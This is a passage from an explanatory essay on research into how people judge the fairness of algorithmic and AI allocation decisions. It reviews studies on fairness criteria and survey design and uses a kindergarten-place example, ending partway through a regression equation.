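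Participants who saw only their own share accepted 85 percent of shares that met the fair-share criterion and 78 percent of shares that met it only up to one item, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were much less willing to accept shares that the researchers had deliberately made small.

The choice of question mattered far more. Han and colleagues reported that participants who could see all four shares called theirs acceptable 73 percent of the time, but those who could swap kept theirs only 31 percent of the time. A participant can think a $73 share is fair and still prefer one worth $101. When participants knew only their own values, they took 85 percent of their chances to swap for a share worth more to them, compared with 72 percent when they could see that the other pirate would lose by the swap.

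The study found that people favor envy-freeness, but envy-freeness reliably outperformed fair share only when participants could swap shares. This result is almost guaranteed, because no swap in an envy-free division would benefit the participant, so even a completely greedy one would keep the share. When participants were asked whether their share was acceptable, the two criteria did not differ reliably.

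Hosseini and colleagues also conclude that people judge their share fairer when they can see everyone else's. But only the group whose members saw just their own share received deliberately small shares. For the kinds of share that both this group and the most similar group with full information received, approval was 80 percent in the first group and 86 percent in the second, which is not a statistically significant difference.

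Participants in the pirate study were asked only about their own share. Several commented that their share was acceptable but that this did not make the division fair for the whole crew. *The Fairness Fair* (Hosseini, 2024) also distinguishes "fair for me" from "fair for all". Someone who envies nobody may still think a division is unfair because she got the most.

Nearly all participants agreed about very large and very small shares, but they were divided over shares that met only one of the weaker criteria, which they accepted about half the time. Han and colleagues put the same questions to seven language models, whose answers matched those of individual participants 55 to 67 percent of the time. Because participants disagreed, even a model that always gave the majority answer would have matched them less than 100 percent of the time.

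### When groups differ

Criteria for groups compare how often a system gives people in each group a good result, or how often it is right about them. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs. In group A, 60 are qualified, and in group B, 30 are. An employer who cannot identify the qualified applicants perfectly makes these decisions:

| What to compare | Group A | Group B | Criterion that requires equality |
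|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who get offers | 40 of 60 (67%) | 20 of 30 (67%) | Equal opportunity |
| Unqualified applicants who get offers | 4 of 40 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | Equalized odds, together with the row above |
| All applicants who get offers | 44 of 100 | 27 of 100 | Demographic parity |
| Correct decisions | 76 of 100 | 83 of 100 | Accuracy parity |

The employer treats qualified applicants alike in both groups, and unqualified ones too, yet fails demographic parity and accuracy parity because the groups have different base rates (proportions of qualified people). To give 40 offers to each group, the employer would have to hire at least 10 unqualified people from group B and turn away at least 20 qualified people from group A. Even an employer who never made a mistake would violate demographic parity, making 60 offers to group A and 30 to group B.

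An early experiment suggested that people prefer demographic parity. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) showed online workers ten imaginary people at a time, along with two algorithms' predictions about each person and the correct answers. The workers chose which algorithm was more discriminatory in up to 20 such comparisons. After each choice, a program selected the next comparison to narrow down which of four fairness criteria best fitted that worker's answers.

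Demographic parity best fitted participants' views in predictions of both crime and skin cancer, although the researchers had expected most people to want equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for skin cancer. Demographic parity is also the easiest criterion to check by eye, but the result held when the researchers calculated the relevant figures for participants. The method matched each participant with one of four criteria, even if the participant's own idea of fairness was not among them.

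Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested what happens when people learn that groups differ. In one of their questions, a hospital uses AI to detect cancer in patients of two races. A model trained only on Race A is 88 percent accurate, a model trained only on Race B is 78 percent accurate, and there is three times as much training data for Race A. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7:

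- 88 percent accuracy for both races
- 83 percent for both
- 88 percent for Race A and 78 percent for Race B

Across 28 questions, the researchers varied the accuracy of the separate models and the amount of data. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred final systems that were equally accurate for both races. When the models' accuracy differed by 10 points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. They rated it significantly higher than the system that set both races' accuracy at the midpoint, but it was less certain that they preferred it to the system that raised both to the higher figure.

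This preference is surprising because raising accuracy for Race B from 78 to 88 percent would not reduce it for Race A. Participants may have thought that cancer was simply harder to detect in one group. The findings about data give this explanation some support. When the group with more data also had the more accurate model, participants did not significantly prefer any system. When the group with more data had the less accurate model, so that a shortage of data could not explain the gap, participants more clearly favored keeping the gap. They may also have doubted that a system could reach 88 percent for Race B or, as Tong and colleagues suggest, have used the first figures they saw as a reference point.

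Tong and colleagues recruited an unusual sample, mainly through a university's computer science mailing lists, student dormitories and LinkedIn groups on data science. Of the 380 people who started, they kept 85. They dropped people who did not finish, answered too fast, gave inconsistent answers or gave almost the same rating throughout. That last rule would exclude anyone who thought all three systems were equally fair. Their statistical tests treated ratings from the same person as independent, so the reported significance levels are only rough.

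Participants also did not see the base rates themselves. The researchers feared that cancer rates would confuse people, so they used the accuracy of separate models instead. The study therefore does not overturn the earlier finding about demographic parity, which concerns how often people receive a positive prediction, not how often the prediction is correct. But it suggests that support for equality between groups can weaken when people hear of a difference that might justify inequality.

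### Merit, race and politics

Other studies ask whether a person's group should count at all. In Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, a loan officer has $50,000 for two applicants who each want all of it. If one has a repayment rate of 70 percent and the other 40 percent, the officer could give everything to the first, $25,000 to each, or amounts in proportion to their rates:

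*first applicant's share = 70 ÷ (70 + 40) = 64 percent, or about $31,800.*

The proportional split uses the formula that Jain and colleagues proposed for lotteries, but divides money instead of chances. The 200 participants rated it fairer than the equal split for all four pairs of repayment rates. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, except when the rates were far apart (90 and 10 percent, or 100 and 20 percent), where the two ratings did not differ reliably.

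Saxena and colleagues then told 1,800 other people that one applicant was Black and the other white. The proportional split remained the favorite overall. When the rates were far apart, participants thought giving everything to the stronger applicant was fairer than splitting equally, but only if the stronger applicant was Black. The researchers interpret this as some support for affirmative action (policies that favor historically disadvantaged groups).

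In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked openly about such policies and recorded respondents' politics and race. Their 1,193 American participants read about an algorithm that recommended whom to interview for a job or release on bail. Depending on the version, the algorithm treated everyone equally, prioritized members of groups that had historically faced discrimination, or prioritized members of groups that had historically been favored.

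Participants of all political views gave high ratings to the algorithm that treated everyone equally, and overall they preferred it to both alternatives. They disagreed about the algorithm that prioritized disadvantaged groups. For hiring, liberals trusted and supported it more than conservatives did. For bail, the clearer division was by race, with white participants rating it less fair than others did. Reading two paragraphs about historical injustice did not significantly change anyone's views of the algorithms, so the disagreement does not seem to come from a lack of that information.

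People who agree about equal treatment may still hold incompatible criteria. They read that the algorithm was equally likely to recommend candidates whatever their group. Some could take this to mean that equally qualified people have equal chances, and others that both groups receive offers at equal rates. The employer in the example above meets the first criterion but not the second.

### The same people, a different service

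Which criterion people prefer also depends on what they are allocating. Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, had 747 American online workers play a social worker or a doctor and each make ten choices between pairs of imaginary people. The people in each pair differed at random in age, occupation, health, criminal record and four other attributes. Depending on their group, participants allocated help with college fees, housing, relief from mild Covid pain or a life-saving Covid treatment.

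For every service, participants favored people with children and disfavored those with a history of violent crime. Their preferences about age depended on the service. They were more likely than chance would predict to give 70-year-olds housing or pain relief, but less likely to give them help with fees or the life-saving treatment. An algorithm whose weight for age came from the housing survey would thus contradict what people wanted for life-saving care.

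Respondents' politics affected their allocations even though they stood to gain nothing. Democrats allocated almost 10 percent more to fellow Democrats, and Republicans about 5 percent more to fellow Republicans. Democrats also favored people who had grown up poor over those from upper-class families, by nearly 10 percent, while Republicans made no significant distinction. The party preference is favoritism toward one's own side, but the difference over class background looks like a real disagreement about the criterion, and an average across all respondents would hide both.

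Wording mattered less in Hannan and colleagues' study. Asking respondents which choice was "most fair", instead of whom they would choose, significantly changed the pattern of answers only for college fees. This need not conflict with the large effect of the question in the pirate study. Adding the word "fair" left respondents with the same choice to make, whereas offering the pirates a swap let them improve their share instead of judging it.

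People's accounts of their own criteria mostly matched their choices. However, respondents afterwards overstated how much health had mattered to them, especially for the life-saving treatment. A city might therefore get different answers if it asked parents how much weight hours should have than if it asked them to choose between two families.

### Do people understand the rules they endorse?

A person's opinion about a rule is of limited use if they have misunderstood it. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested people's understanding by explaining a fairness rule and then asking nine questions about it. One question was whether demographic parity always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. It does not, because the employer with 40 offers for each group might have to pass over a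 more qualified applicant in one group for a less qualified applicant in the other.

In the first study, 147 Americans read about demographic parity. Those who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 correct answers out of nine, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed with it. Some people apparently agreed with the rule without fully understanding it. More than a third of participants also said they had answered at least partly from their own ideas of fairness rather than the rule.

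A second study with 349 people covered demographic parity, equalized odds and two versions of equal opportunity. After the researchers dropped questions that worked badly, the average score was 53 percent. This is low, given that seven of the nine original questions had only two possible answers. People who disliked the rule or disagreed with it again understood it better, but the correlation was very weak (0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Participants' confidence that they could apply the rule was unrelated to their scores, so asking people whether they understand a criterion is a poor way to check that they do.

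Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule also see its trade-offs. If so, explaining a criterion better could reduce support for it. The critics are not necessarily right, but a high approval rate means little unless the researchers also tested comprehension.

### Hints about the procedure

These studies are meant to measure opinions of a criterion, but most of them also tell respondents something about who applies it.

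| Study | Who allocates or predicts | What respondents judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | Nobody specified | Their own share |
| Tong and colleagues | An AI system | Accuracy for two groups |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Two algorithms | Which one discriminates more |
| Saxena and colleagues | A human loan officer | Three divisions of a loan |
| Lima and colleagues | An algorithm that advises people | How it treats groups |
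| Hannan and colleagues | The respondent | Which of two people should get a service |
| Saha and colleagues | A human manager | A written rule |

Lima and colleagues give the strongest hint in their description of equal treatment, where they praise the algorithm for the impartiality that makes people accept decisions whatever the criterion. They also leave the rest of the criterion unexamined. The hiring algorithm scored résumés and cover letters after learning from past human decisions, and participants could not say whether those decisions had rewarded the right things. Srivastava and colleagues gave a hint in the other direction by telling participants that algorithms inevitably make errors, some of which can ruin lives. But the two algorithms in each comparison were equally accurate, so this warning should have affected opinions of both about equally.

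Merely describing how a division came about could produce a fair process effect. In Hosseini's example, three people take turns choosing from four items and get shares they value at 16, 8 and 11. Another division would give them 16, 9 and 11, which is better for one person and worse for nobody. Hosseini suggests that people may still consider the first division fairer because it came from taking turns. The pirate study avoids this problem by not telling participants who divided the treasure, although they may have imagined a captain or a vote.

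Saha and colleagues came closest to asking about a criterion alone. They wrote out the rule, tested whether participants understood it, and asked whether they agreed with it. They left algorithms out so that opinions about machines would not affect the answers. But they introduced the rule as one a manager must follow to be fair, so participants who agreed with it may have thought it was right or just accepted the researchers' description of it as fair.

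## How do surveys confuse acceptance with agreement?

Saha and colleagues at least stated a fairness criterion before asking people whether they agreed with it, which most surveys about algorithms never do. Respondents read about a decision, or receive one, and rate how fair it was. Researchers then have to work out whether a high rating means that people accept the procedure, agree with the criterion or just liked the result. The wording of the questions and the way researchers combine the answers often make this impossible.

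### One question about fairness

Suppose the kindergarten city asks its parents a single question, "Is our system for allocating places fair?" Of these parents, 30 percent agree that working hours should decide, and 60 percent think the city applies its rule impartially. The two opinions are independent, so parents who agree with the criterion are no more likely than the others to find the city impartial. Parents answer "fair" if they hold either opinion. Only those who reject the criterion and also doubt the city's impartiality answer "unfair", so the share who say "fair" is

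*1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72.*

The city can announce that 72 percent of parents consider its system fair, although 70 percent think it uses the wrong criterion. The figure would also be 72 percent if 60 percent agreed with the criterion and only 30 percent found the city impartial.

| | 30% agree with the criterion, 60% find the city impartial | 60% agree with the criterion, 30% find the city impartial |
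|---|---|---|
| Hold both opinions | 18% | 18% |
| Only agree with the criterion | 12% | 42% |
| Only find the city impartial | 42% | 12% |
| Hold neither opinion | 28% | 28% |
| **Say "fair"** | **72%** | **72%** |

Neither surveying more parents nor repeating the survey would show a city whether its problem is with its rule, as in the left-hand column, or with its officials, as in the right-hand column. If 80 percent say "fair" the following year, agreement with the criterion may have risen from 30 to 50 percent, or belief in the city's impartiality may have risen from 60 to about 71 percent.

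The 72 percent also depends on what parents mean by "fair" and on how their opinions overlap. If parents said "fair" only when they held both opinions, 18 percent would say it. If either opinion is enough but the two are not independent, the share could range from 60 percent, when everyone who agrees with the criterion also finds the city impartial, to 90 percent, when nobody holds both opinions.

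In *Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions*, Marcinkowski, Kieslich and colleagues measured distributive and procedural fairness separately. In June 2019 they asked 304 students at a German university to compare a human admissions committee with an AI system that would recommend whom to admit. The students rated one statement about each kind of fairness on a scale from 1 to 5.

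| Statement | Human committee | AI system | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The selection of applicants is fair" | 2.97 | 3.42 | 0.45 |
| "The procedure is unbiased" | 2.36 | 4.16 | 1.80 |

The AI's lead was four times as large for lack of bias as for fairness, so a survey that treated the two words as equivalent would have exaggerated how much fairer students thought the AI was. But the first statement is still ambiguous, because "selection" can mean the act of choosing or the people chosen. German universities fill most restricted places with the applicants with the best school grades, and a student who thinks grades should count for less might give a low rating under either meaning.

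Marcinkowski and colleagues say the AI was rated higher on the first statement because students considered its output less biased. This is possible, but it treats an answer about distributive fairness as an answer about impartiality. The students also learned that the AI would analyze all the available data on applicants, so some may have pictured a broader criterion than the committee's. In that case, the criterion changed along with the allocator, as it did in Claudy and colleagues' second study.

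### Is the criterion part of the procedure?

Asking about procedures and outcomes separately would help more if researchers agreed on which of the two includes the fairness criterion. Lee and colleagues, whose participants divided snacks with Spliddit, count it as part of procedural justice. Their framework includes "standards validity", the extent to which people consider the decision-maker's rules fair and warranted. They cite research on layoffs in which employees' views of fairness depended on whether they thought the company had used an appropriate criterion, such as seniority, merit or job function. Their example of an invalid standard is using race to decide who gets a loan.

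Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, treat the choice of criterion as part of distributive fairness. They describe university applicants who consider admissions fair because places depend on earlier grades and performance, regardless of the process the university used. For procedural fairness, they ask whether the evaluation criteria were transparent and consistent. On this account, choosing grades as the criterion concerns distributive fairness, while applying the same grade requirement to everyone concerns procedural fairness.

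The fairness criterion appears in Marcinkowski and colleagues' accounts of both distributive and procedural fairness. They write that judgments of distributive fairness depend on which norms people accept, such as equality or need. But their discussion of procedural fairness includes a survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues about which information an algorithm may fairly use. Choosing that information often means choosing the criterion. For example, a university that gives its program only grades has decided that grades determine who gets in.

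A rule can reasonably be classed as part of the procedure, because it exists before anyone applies, or as part of the distribution, because it determines who gets what. But studies that class it differently are hard to compare. A father who trusts the city but thinks income should decide the outcome would give a lower procedural rating on a questionnaire that used Lee and colleagues' definition, and a lower distributive rating on one that used Esch and colleagues'. Two studies of the same parents could therefore report different results, one that parents object to the procedure and the other that they object only to the distribution.

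A survey may not measure agreement with the criterion even if its framework includes the criterion. Lee and colleagues asked participants to rate statements such as "My assignment is fair" and "The overall result for the group was fair". These statements are about the outcome, and the survey had no question about whether maximizing the product of everyone's points was the right goal. The only evidence of participants' views on that goal comes from the interviews.

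### What a widely used questionnaire leaves out

Esch and colleagues measured fairness with a German version of the questionnaire that Colquitt (2001) introduced in *On the dimensionality of organizational justice*. Its four parts cover procedural justice, distributive justice, respectful treatment and adequate explanation. Colquitt based the questions closely on the classic theories and tested them at a university and among employees of a car-parts manufacturer. A confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether people's answers cluster as a theory predicts, supported the four-part division.

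None of the questions is directly about whether the allocator used the right criterion. The procedural ones largely follow Leventhal's rules, so a parent who finds the criterion immoral could object under the question about ethical standards. But a parent who merely thinks income would be a better criterion has no obvious place to say so.

The distributive questions come closer to measuring agreement, but they have a criterion built in, so they don't measure whether people agree with it. Two of Colquitt's four questions are about how far an outcome reflects "the effort you have put into your work" and whether it is "justified given your performance", and the other two also compare the outcome with what the person has done or contributed. This makes sense for pay in a company where everyone agrees that merit should decide. In the kindergarten city, the same questions could mislead in both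 directions. Two parents with demanding jobs might say that their place fully reflects their effort, and so score high on distributive justice, even though they think places should go to the poorest families. If the city switched to ranking by income, an unemployed father might score low because he says his place does not reflect his effort at all, even though he is sure that income is the right criterion.

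Researchers who study other kinds of allocation usually adapt the wording, as Esch and colleagues did where necessary. But unless the new wording leaves open what people should be rewarded for, respondents are still judging the outcome by a criterion the researchers picked.

Colquitt et al. (2015) also point out that questionnaires of this kind measure only how far an allocator has followed the rules of justice, not how far it has violated them. A parent who says that a result reflects effort "to a small extent" could mean that the city wrongly ignored effort or that effort was rightly irrelevant.

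### A good result improves the rating of the procedure

Even when a question is clearly about the procedure, people can answer about the outcome. Esch and colleagues tested this with 929 adults in Germany. Each took part in four imaginary allocations, of work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. The researchers told participants that 40 other people were taking part too. Participants stated their preferences, waited while an AI supposedly decided for the whole group, and learned whether they had received the option they wanted. In fact, there was no AI, and every participant got their preferred option in two randomly chosen allocations and something else in the other two.

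On five-point scales, getting the preferred option raised ratings of distributive fairness by 1.44 points, procedural fairness by 0.83, trust in the AI by 0.65 and acceptance of the decision by 0.69. Chance alone determined who got the preferred option, so better procedures cannot explain why some participants did better. Participants rated the procedure higher because they had done well, even though they knew the decisions would not really affect them.

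Some of this increase may be reasonable. Colquitt's procedural questions include whether people had influence over the outcome, and someone who asks for a garden plot by the river and gets it has some reason to think they did. But getting the plot doesn't show them whether the AI treated everybody alike, and a single procedural score combines influence with consistency and lack of bias. It is therefore unclear how much of the 0.83-point increase came from a sensible inference and how much from being pleased with the outcome.

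Esch and colleagues also varied how the AI was explained to participants. Some received no explanation, some a short summary of what it had taken into account, and some a technical account with a diagram of a neural network and a table of other participants' preferences. The researchers compared these groups using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a model that includes an effect than one that leaves it out. They found strong evidence that the amount of explanation had no overall effect on perceived fairness, trust or acceptance, although its effect on distributive ratings seemed to depend on the outcome and the type of task.

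People may still care which criterion an AI uses. The short summary for the allocation of work tasks listed the factors the AI had weighed: the task a person wanted, their experience and qualifications, and whether they liked to work alone or in a team. Participants who read it knew roughly what the criterion was, while those who received no explanation had to guess. The averages would be equal if readers ignored the list, but also if some approved of the factors and others disapproved about as much. Lee and colleagues note that transparency lets people judge a standard, and that its effect on perceived fairness depends on whether they think the standard is fair. Esch and colleagues did not ask about the factors, so their results cannot show whether approval and disapproval canceled out.

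A field experiment produced a similar pattern with real outcomes. In Esch, Fares and colleagues' *AI-Based Decision Making* (2026), 329 students in 39 university courses listed the topics they wanted to work on. The same algorithm then matched students to topics in every course. In some courses, the lecturer said an AI had made the decisions. In others, the lecturer took a break of two or three minutes, to be believable, and then claimed to have made them personally. Lecturers in about half the courses also told students the process was fair.

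Neither the supposed decision-maker nor the assurance of fairness seemed to affect students' fairness ratings. For overall fairness, the Bayes factor was 0.19 in both cases, so the data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. But students who considered their topic more favorable gave higher ratings on all four parts of the fairness questionnaire, including those about explanations and respectful treatment.

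This link is harder to interpret than the one in the online experiment because students rated how favorable their topic was after the allocation, and a student who felt badly treated might have rated the same topic lower. The study does show that high fairness ratings can be hard to explain even when the allocator applies the same rule everywhere. Students may have thought that preferences were the right basis for assigning topics, or they may just have been glad to get a good one.

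Personal results can even outweigh evidence that an algorithm treats groups unequally. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The 579 workers in the analysis read about an algorithm that would award a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Some saw nearly equal error rates for every group, while others saw large differences, such as 2.6 percent for men and 10.7 percent for women. The researchers then told each worker, at random, that they had passed or failed.

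Failing lowered the fairness rating by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, whereas unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. Workers who expected to pass could have taken a failure as a sign that the algorithm made mistakes. But failing also lowered ratings among workers who expected to fail, so this cannot fully explain the drop. Three other factors had no significant overall effect: whether the company published details of the algorithm, who had built it, and whether staff reviewed its decisions.

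The rating averaged workers' answers to six statements, including that "the process described is fair", that the resulting decisions would be fair, that the process would lead to great hiring decisions, and that it would make mistakes. A worker could think that the process was even-handed but would choose the wrong people, and the average would hide this. Workers also did not learn what someone had to do to deserve the qualification, so even those who gave the algorithm top marks could not have agreed with its criterion. They may have trusted it to find the best workers.

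### Scores that rise and fall together

People who rate a procedure highly usually also rate its outcome highly. A meta-analysis by Hauenstein and colleagues found a strong average correlation between the two ratings. This correlation does not by itself show that people barely distinguish between procedures and outcomes, or that accepting a procedure is much the same as agreeing with its criterion.

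The correlation does not support the second inference, because a distributive rating can also reflect errors in applying the criterion or the fair process effect. A strong correlation also does not mean that nearly everyone gives matching answers. If both ratings follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.6, about 30 percent of people will be above average on one and below average on the other.

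Winning and losing can also create a correlation between unrelated opinions. Suppose people's views of the procedure have nothing to do with their views of the distribution, and both vary with a standard deviation of one point. Half of the people then get what they want, and this raises their ratings by the amounts that Esch and colleagues found in the online experiment, 0.83 and 1.44 points. The variance of a result that half the people get is 0.25, so the correlation between the ratings becomes

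*(0.83 × 1.44 × 0.25) ÷ √[(1 + 0.83² × 0.25) × (1 + 1.44² × 0.25)] ≈ 0.22.*

This is well short of a strong correlation, so it cannot explain the whole relationship in real surveys. Other influences, such as a respondent's general mood or a habit of ticking the same box, could strengthen the correlation. Part of the relationship may also be real, if organizations that make decisions carefully also tend to distribute things well.

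A meta-analysis by Linda Skitka and colleagues examined a different pair of judgments, whether an outcome is favorable and whether it is fair. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, it found that people distinguish between the two. Whether an outcome was favorable explained 24 percent of the variation in people's satisfaction with a task (a correlation of about 0.49), but only 7 percent of the variation in their commitment to an organization (about 0.26).

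Skitka and colleagues' distinction between fairness and personal gain is useful for surveys because it means that people who call a decision fair are not simply saying that it benefited them. But a refused family that calls the list fair may agree that hours should decide, or may only trust the city, and the distinction does not separate these two reasons.

Researchers often average scores that rise and fall together, as Wang and colleagues did with their six statements. They can cite Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of questions and was 0.91 out of a maximum of 1 for those six statements. But a high alpha doesn't prove that the questions measure the same opinion. If passing a test raises people's answers to every question, the answers will correlate more strongly even if the questions are about different things.

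In the field experiment with university topics, the scores for overall fairness match the plain average of the questionnaire's four parts, so they can conceal differences between those parts.

| Part of the questionnaire | Average ratings in the four groups, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Procedure | 2.99 to 3.26 |
| Distribution | 3.66 to 3.79 |
| Explanation | 3.75 to 3.99 |
| Respectful treatment | 4.14 to 4.40 |
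| Overall fairness | 3.66 to 3.79 |

The overall score of nearly 3.8 suggests that students were fairly content, but it combines a rating of the procedure close to the middle of the scale with a much higher rating of the lecturer's manners. Another course could have reached the same overall score if students had admired the procedure but found the lecturer rude. The pooled fairness score in the Minecraft experiment has the same weakness.

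Making a questionnaire more consistent can remove the answers that would reveal disagreement. Researchers normally drop questions that fit poorly with the others, and this is usually harmless. Esch and colleagues dropped one of the three procedural questions from the topic study for this reason, and their results did not change. But suppose a researcher adds a question about whether preferences are the right basis for assigning topics. Many students might think the process was faultless and the basis wrong, or the reverse. Their answers to the new question would then not match their other answers, so the question would do poorly on the usual statistical checks and might be dropped.

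### In defense of overall fairness

Some researchers prefer a single measure. *Psychometric Testing of Organizational Justice Scale* names Kim and Leung (2007) and Olsen and colleagues (2012) as supporters of treating fairness in organizations as one overall perception. Their case is stronger than the problems with averages might suggest. A parent who receives a refusal letter decides whether she has been treated fairly overall, rather than making four separate ratings, and her decision may determine whether she appeals, votes against the mayor or lets the matter rest. That overall judgment is real, and a researcher can reasonably ask for it.

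*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) gives overall fairness a similar role. In its framework, people form a picture of how an AI system works, compare it with their norms and judge the system's overall fairness. That judgment draws on the distribution, the procedure, the explanation and how people were treated, and it helps determine whether they accept the system. The framework is at an early stage and has not yet been tested with data.

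This defense works for predicting what people will do. A city that only wants to know how many complaints to expect might learn enough from the 72 percent who call its system fair. The defense does not work for deciding what to change, because Lindermayr and colleagues themselves assume that people weight the aspects of fairness differently. Two parents may then reach the same overall judgment, one mainly because of the criterion and the other mainly because of the procedure, and the judgment alone will not show which reason mattered more to each parent.

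Even for predicting how people will react, separate questions can be more useful than one overall question. In Marcinkowski and colleagues' survey, students who thought the AI's selection was fair were less inclined to protest if it rejected them, and they thought better of a university that used it. Students who thought its procedure was unbiased were also less inclined to protest, and they were less willing to avoid the university, but they did not think significantly better of it. One overall question would have hidden this difference. However, the students were reporting intentions in an imagined situation, and the researchers' model explained only about 4 percent of the variation in willingness to avoid the university.

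A newer questionnaire covers a wider range of people and situations but does not solve this problem. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in Bangla and English for people in Bangladesh, who rarely appear in this research. The survey covers ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants, and the researchers were still collecting data when they described it. Their main aims are to learn whether people notice unfairness, what harms and benefits they see, how their views vary between situations, and what transparency or control they expect. These aims do not include finding out which rule people think an algorithm should follow, though respondents could mention it in the open-ended answers.

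Lindermayr and colleagues plan to study the criterion more directly by interviewing applicants, caseworkers, developers and others about which information an algorithm may legitimately use. They also want to find out how people think a system works, which would help researchers notice when someone objects to a rule the algorithm does not apply. For example, a parent who wrongly believes that the kindergarten program counts income may call it unfair for that reason alone.

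Their framework still leaves the meaning of distributive fairness unclear. They define it as whether outcomes fit accepted norms such as equity, equality or need, but they also liken it to demographic parity because they think both require outcomes not to depend on a person's group. A city that allocates places by need may well give them to a larger share of lone parents than of couples. Someone who believes in allocation by need would call this fair, but someone who believes in demographic parity between the two groups would not. A questionnaire that scored both beliefs as support for distributive fairness would record these two people as agreeing, even though they disagree about the criterion.

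## How can a study measure the two apart?

Suppose again that 72 percent of parents call the kindergarten city's system fair. Perhaps 60 percent find the city impartial and 30 percent agree that working hours should decide, or perhaps 30 percent find it impartial and 60 percent agree about hours. The city can find out by first asking parents whether hours should decide, and then checking how many of those who say no still call the system fair. In the first case 60 percent of them do, and in the second 30 percent. These parents can't be calling the system fair because they agree with its criterion, since they have just said they don't.

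### Acceptance among people who disagree

Political scientists study courts in a similar way. In *Why Do People Accept Public Policies They Oppose?*, Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005) used a survey experiment to test the theory that people accept unwelcome decisions from institutions they regard as legitimate, meaning entitled to decide. The results broadly supported it. People who like a policy usually accept it whoever made it, so researchers can measure the effect of legitimacy only among the policy's opponents. Gibson (2015), in *Legitimacy Is for Losers*, cites related work by Simon and Scurich, whose participants cared how a judge had reasoned only when they disagreed with the decision.

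A later experiment made sure that every respondent disagreed with the ruling they read about. Americans chose which of three issues mattered most to them: government monitoring of internet searches without a warrant, sales tax on online purchases, or citizenship for children born in the United States to foreigners. They stated their position and then read that the Supreme Court had ruled the other way. Some saw the announcement surrounded by pictures of a gavel, the Court's building and the nine robed justices, while others saw abstract shapes. The researchers had measured support for the Court at the start of the survey, with unrelated questions in between.

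About three-quarters of respondents would have backed a constitutional amendment to overturn the ruling, and about two-thirds wanted someone to challenge it. Those who had expressed more support for the Court beforehand were more accepting of the ruling (a correlation of 0.42). The judicial pictures made no difference on average, but they did affect the two-thirds of respondents who rarely followed news about the Court. In that group, the difference in acceptance between people with the lowest and highest support for the Court was 28 percent of the scale with the abstract shapes and 43 percent with the judicial pictures. Among people with little support for the Court, the judicial pictures reduced acceptance.

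All the respondents in this experiment disagreed with the ruling, so none could have accepted it because they wanted it. But the experiment did not randomly assign support for the Court, so the Court's supporters may have been more accepting for other reasons. Respondents also may have disliked the result without rejecting the criterion behind it. Someone who hates paying tax on online purchases may still think that the Constitution allows the tax and that judges should follow the Constitution. A study of allocation therefore has to ask people which criterion they prefer, as well as whether they like the decision.

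The study should also ask participants again at the end which criterion they prefer. *The Costs of Policy Legitimation* distinguishes acceptance of a court's ruling from "policy support", the belief that the policy itself is good. A respected court might persuade people that a policy is good as well as get them to acquiesce. Similarly, a parent who preferred income might decide, on reading that the city uses hours, that hours make sense. That parent now agrees with the criterion and should no longer be counted among those who accept the decision despite disagreeing.

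### Two allocators and two rules

To measure how much the criterion matters to people who disagree with it, researchers have to vary the allocator and the criterion independently. Studying only people who disagree cannot show this.

Fontana and Braman (2012), in *Judicial Backlash or Just Backlash?*, did something similar with a representative American sample. Their participants read a news story in which either the Supreme Court or Congress had protected a constitutional right, either to gay marriage or to carry a concealed weapon. The researchers also measured participants' worldviews to predict which decision each would welcome. Participants became more supportive of having that institution decide such issues if they liked its decision, and less supportive if they disliked it. If parents react the same way, a parent who dislikes the city's rule may start to find fault with the program,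 and a question about the procedure will partly measure disagreement with the criterion.

Researchers could ask parents whether hours or income should decide who gets a kindergarten place. A week later, they would give each parent, at random, one of four descriptions, in which either an official or a program allocates the places using either the parent's preferred criterion or the other one. Parents would then rate from 1 to 7 how willing they are to let the decision stand. Suppose the averages are as follows.

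| | Preferred criterion | Rival criterion | Penalty for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| **Machine** | 5.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| **Machine's advantage** | 0.6 | 1.4 | |

The machine's average advantage is (0.6 + 1.4) ÷ 2 = 1.0, and the average penalty for using the rival criterion is (1.6 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 1.2. But the penalty is half as large under the machine (0.8) as under the human (1.6). On average, parents who think the rule is wrong are unwilling to accept it from an official (3.4, below the midpoint of 4) but fairly willing to accept it from a program (4.8). They still accept the program's decision less readily than parents who got the criterion they wanted.

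A regression describes the same four averages in one equation. Let *M* be 1 for the machine and 0 for the human, and let *R* be 1 for the rival criterion and 0 for the preferred one:

*rating = 5.0 + 0.6 M − 1.6 R + 0.8 (M × R) + error*

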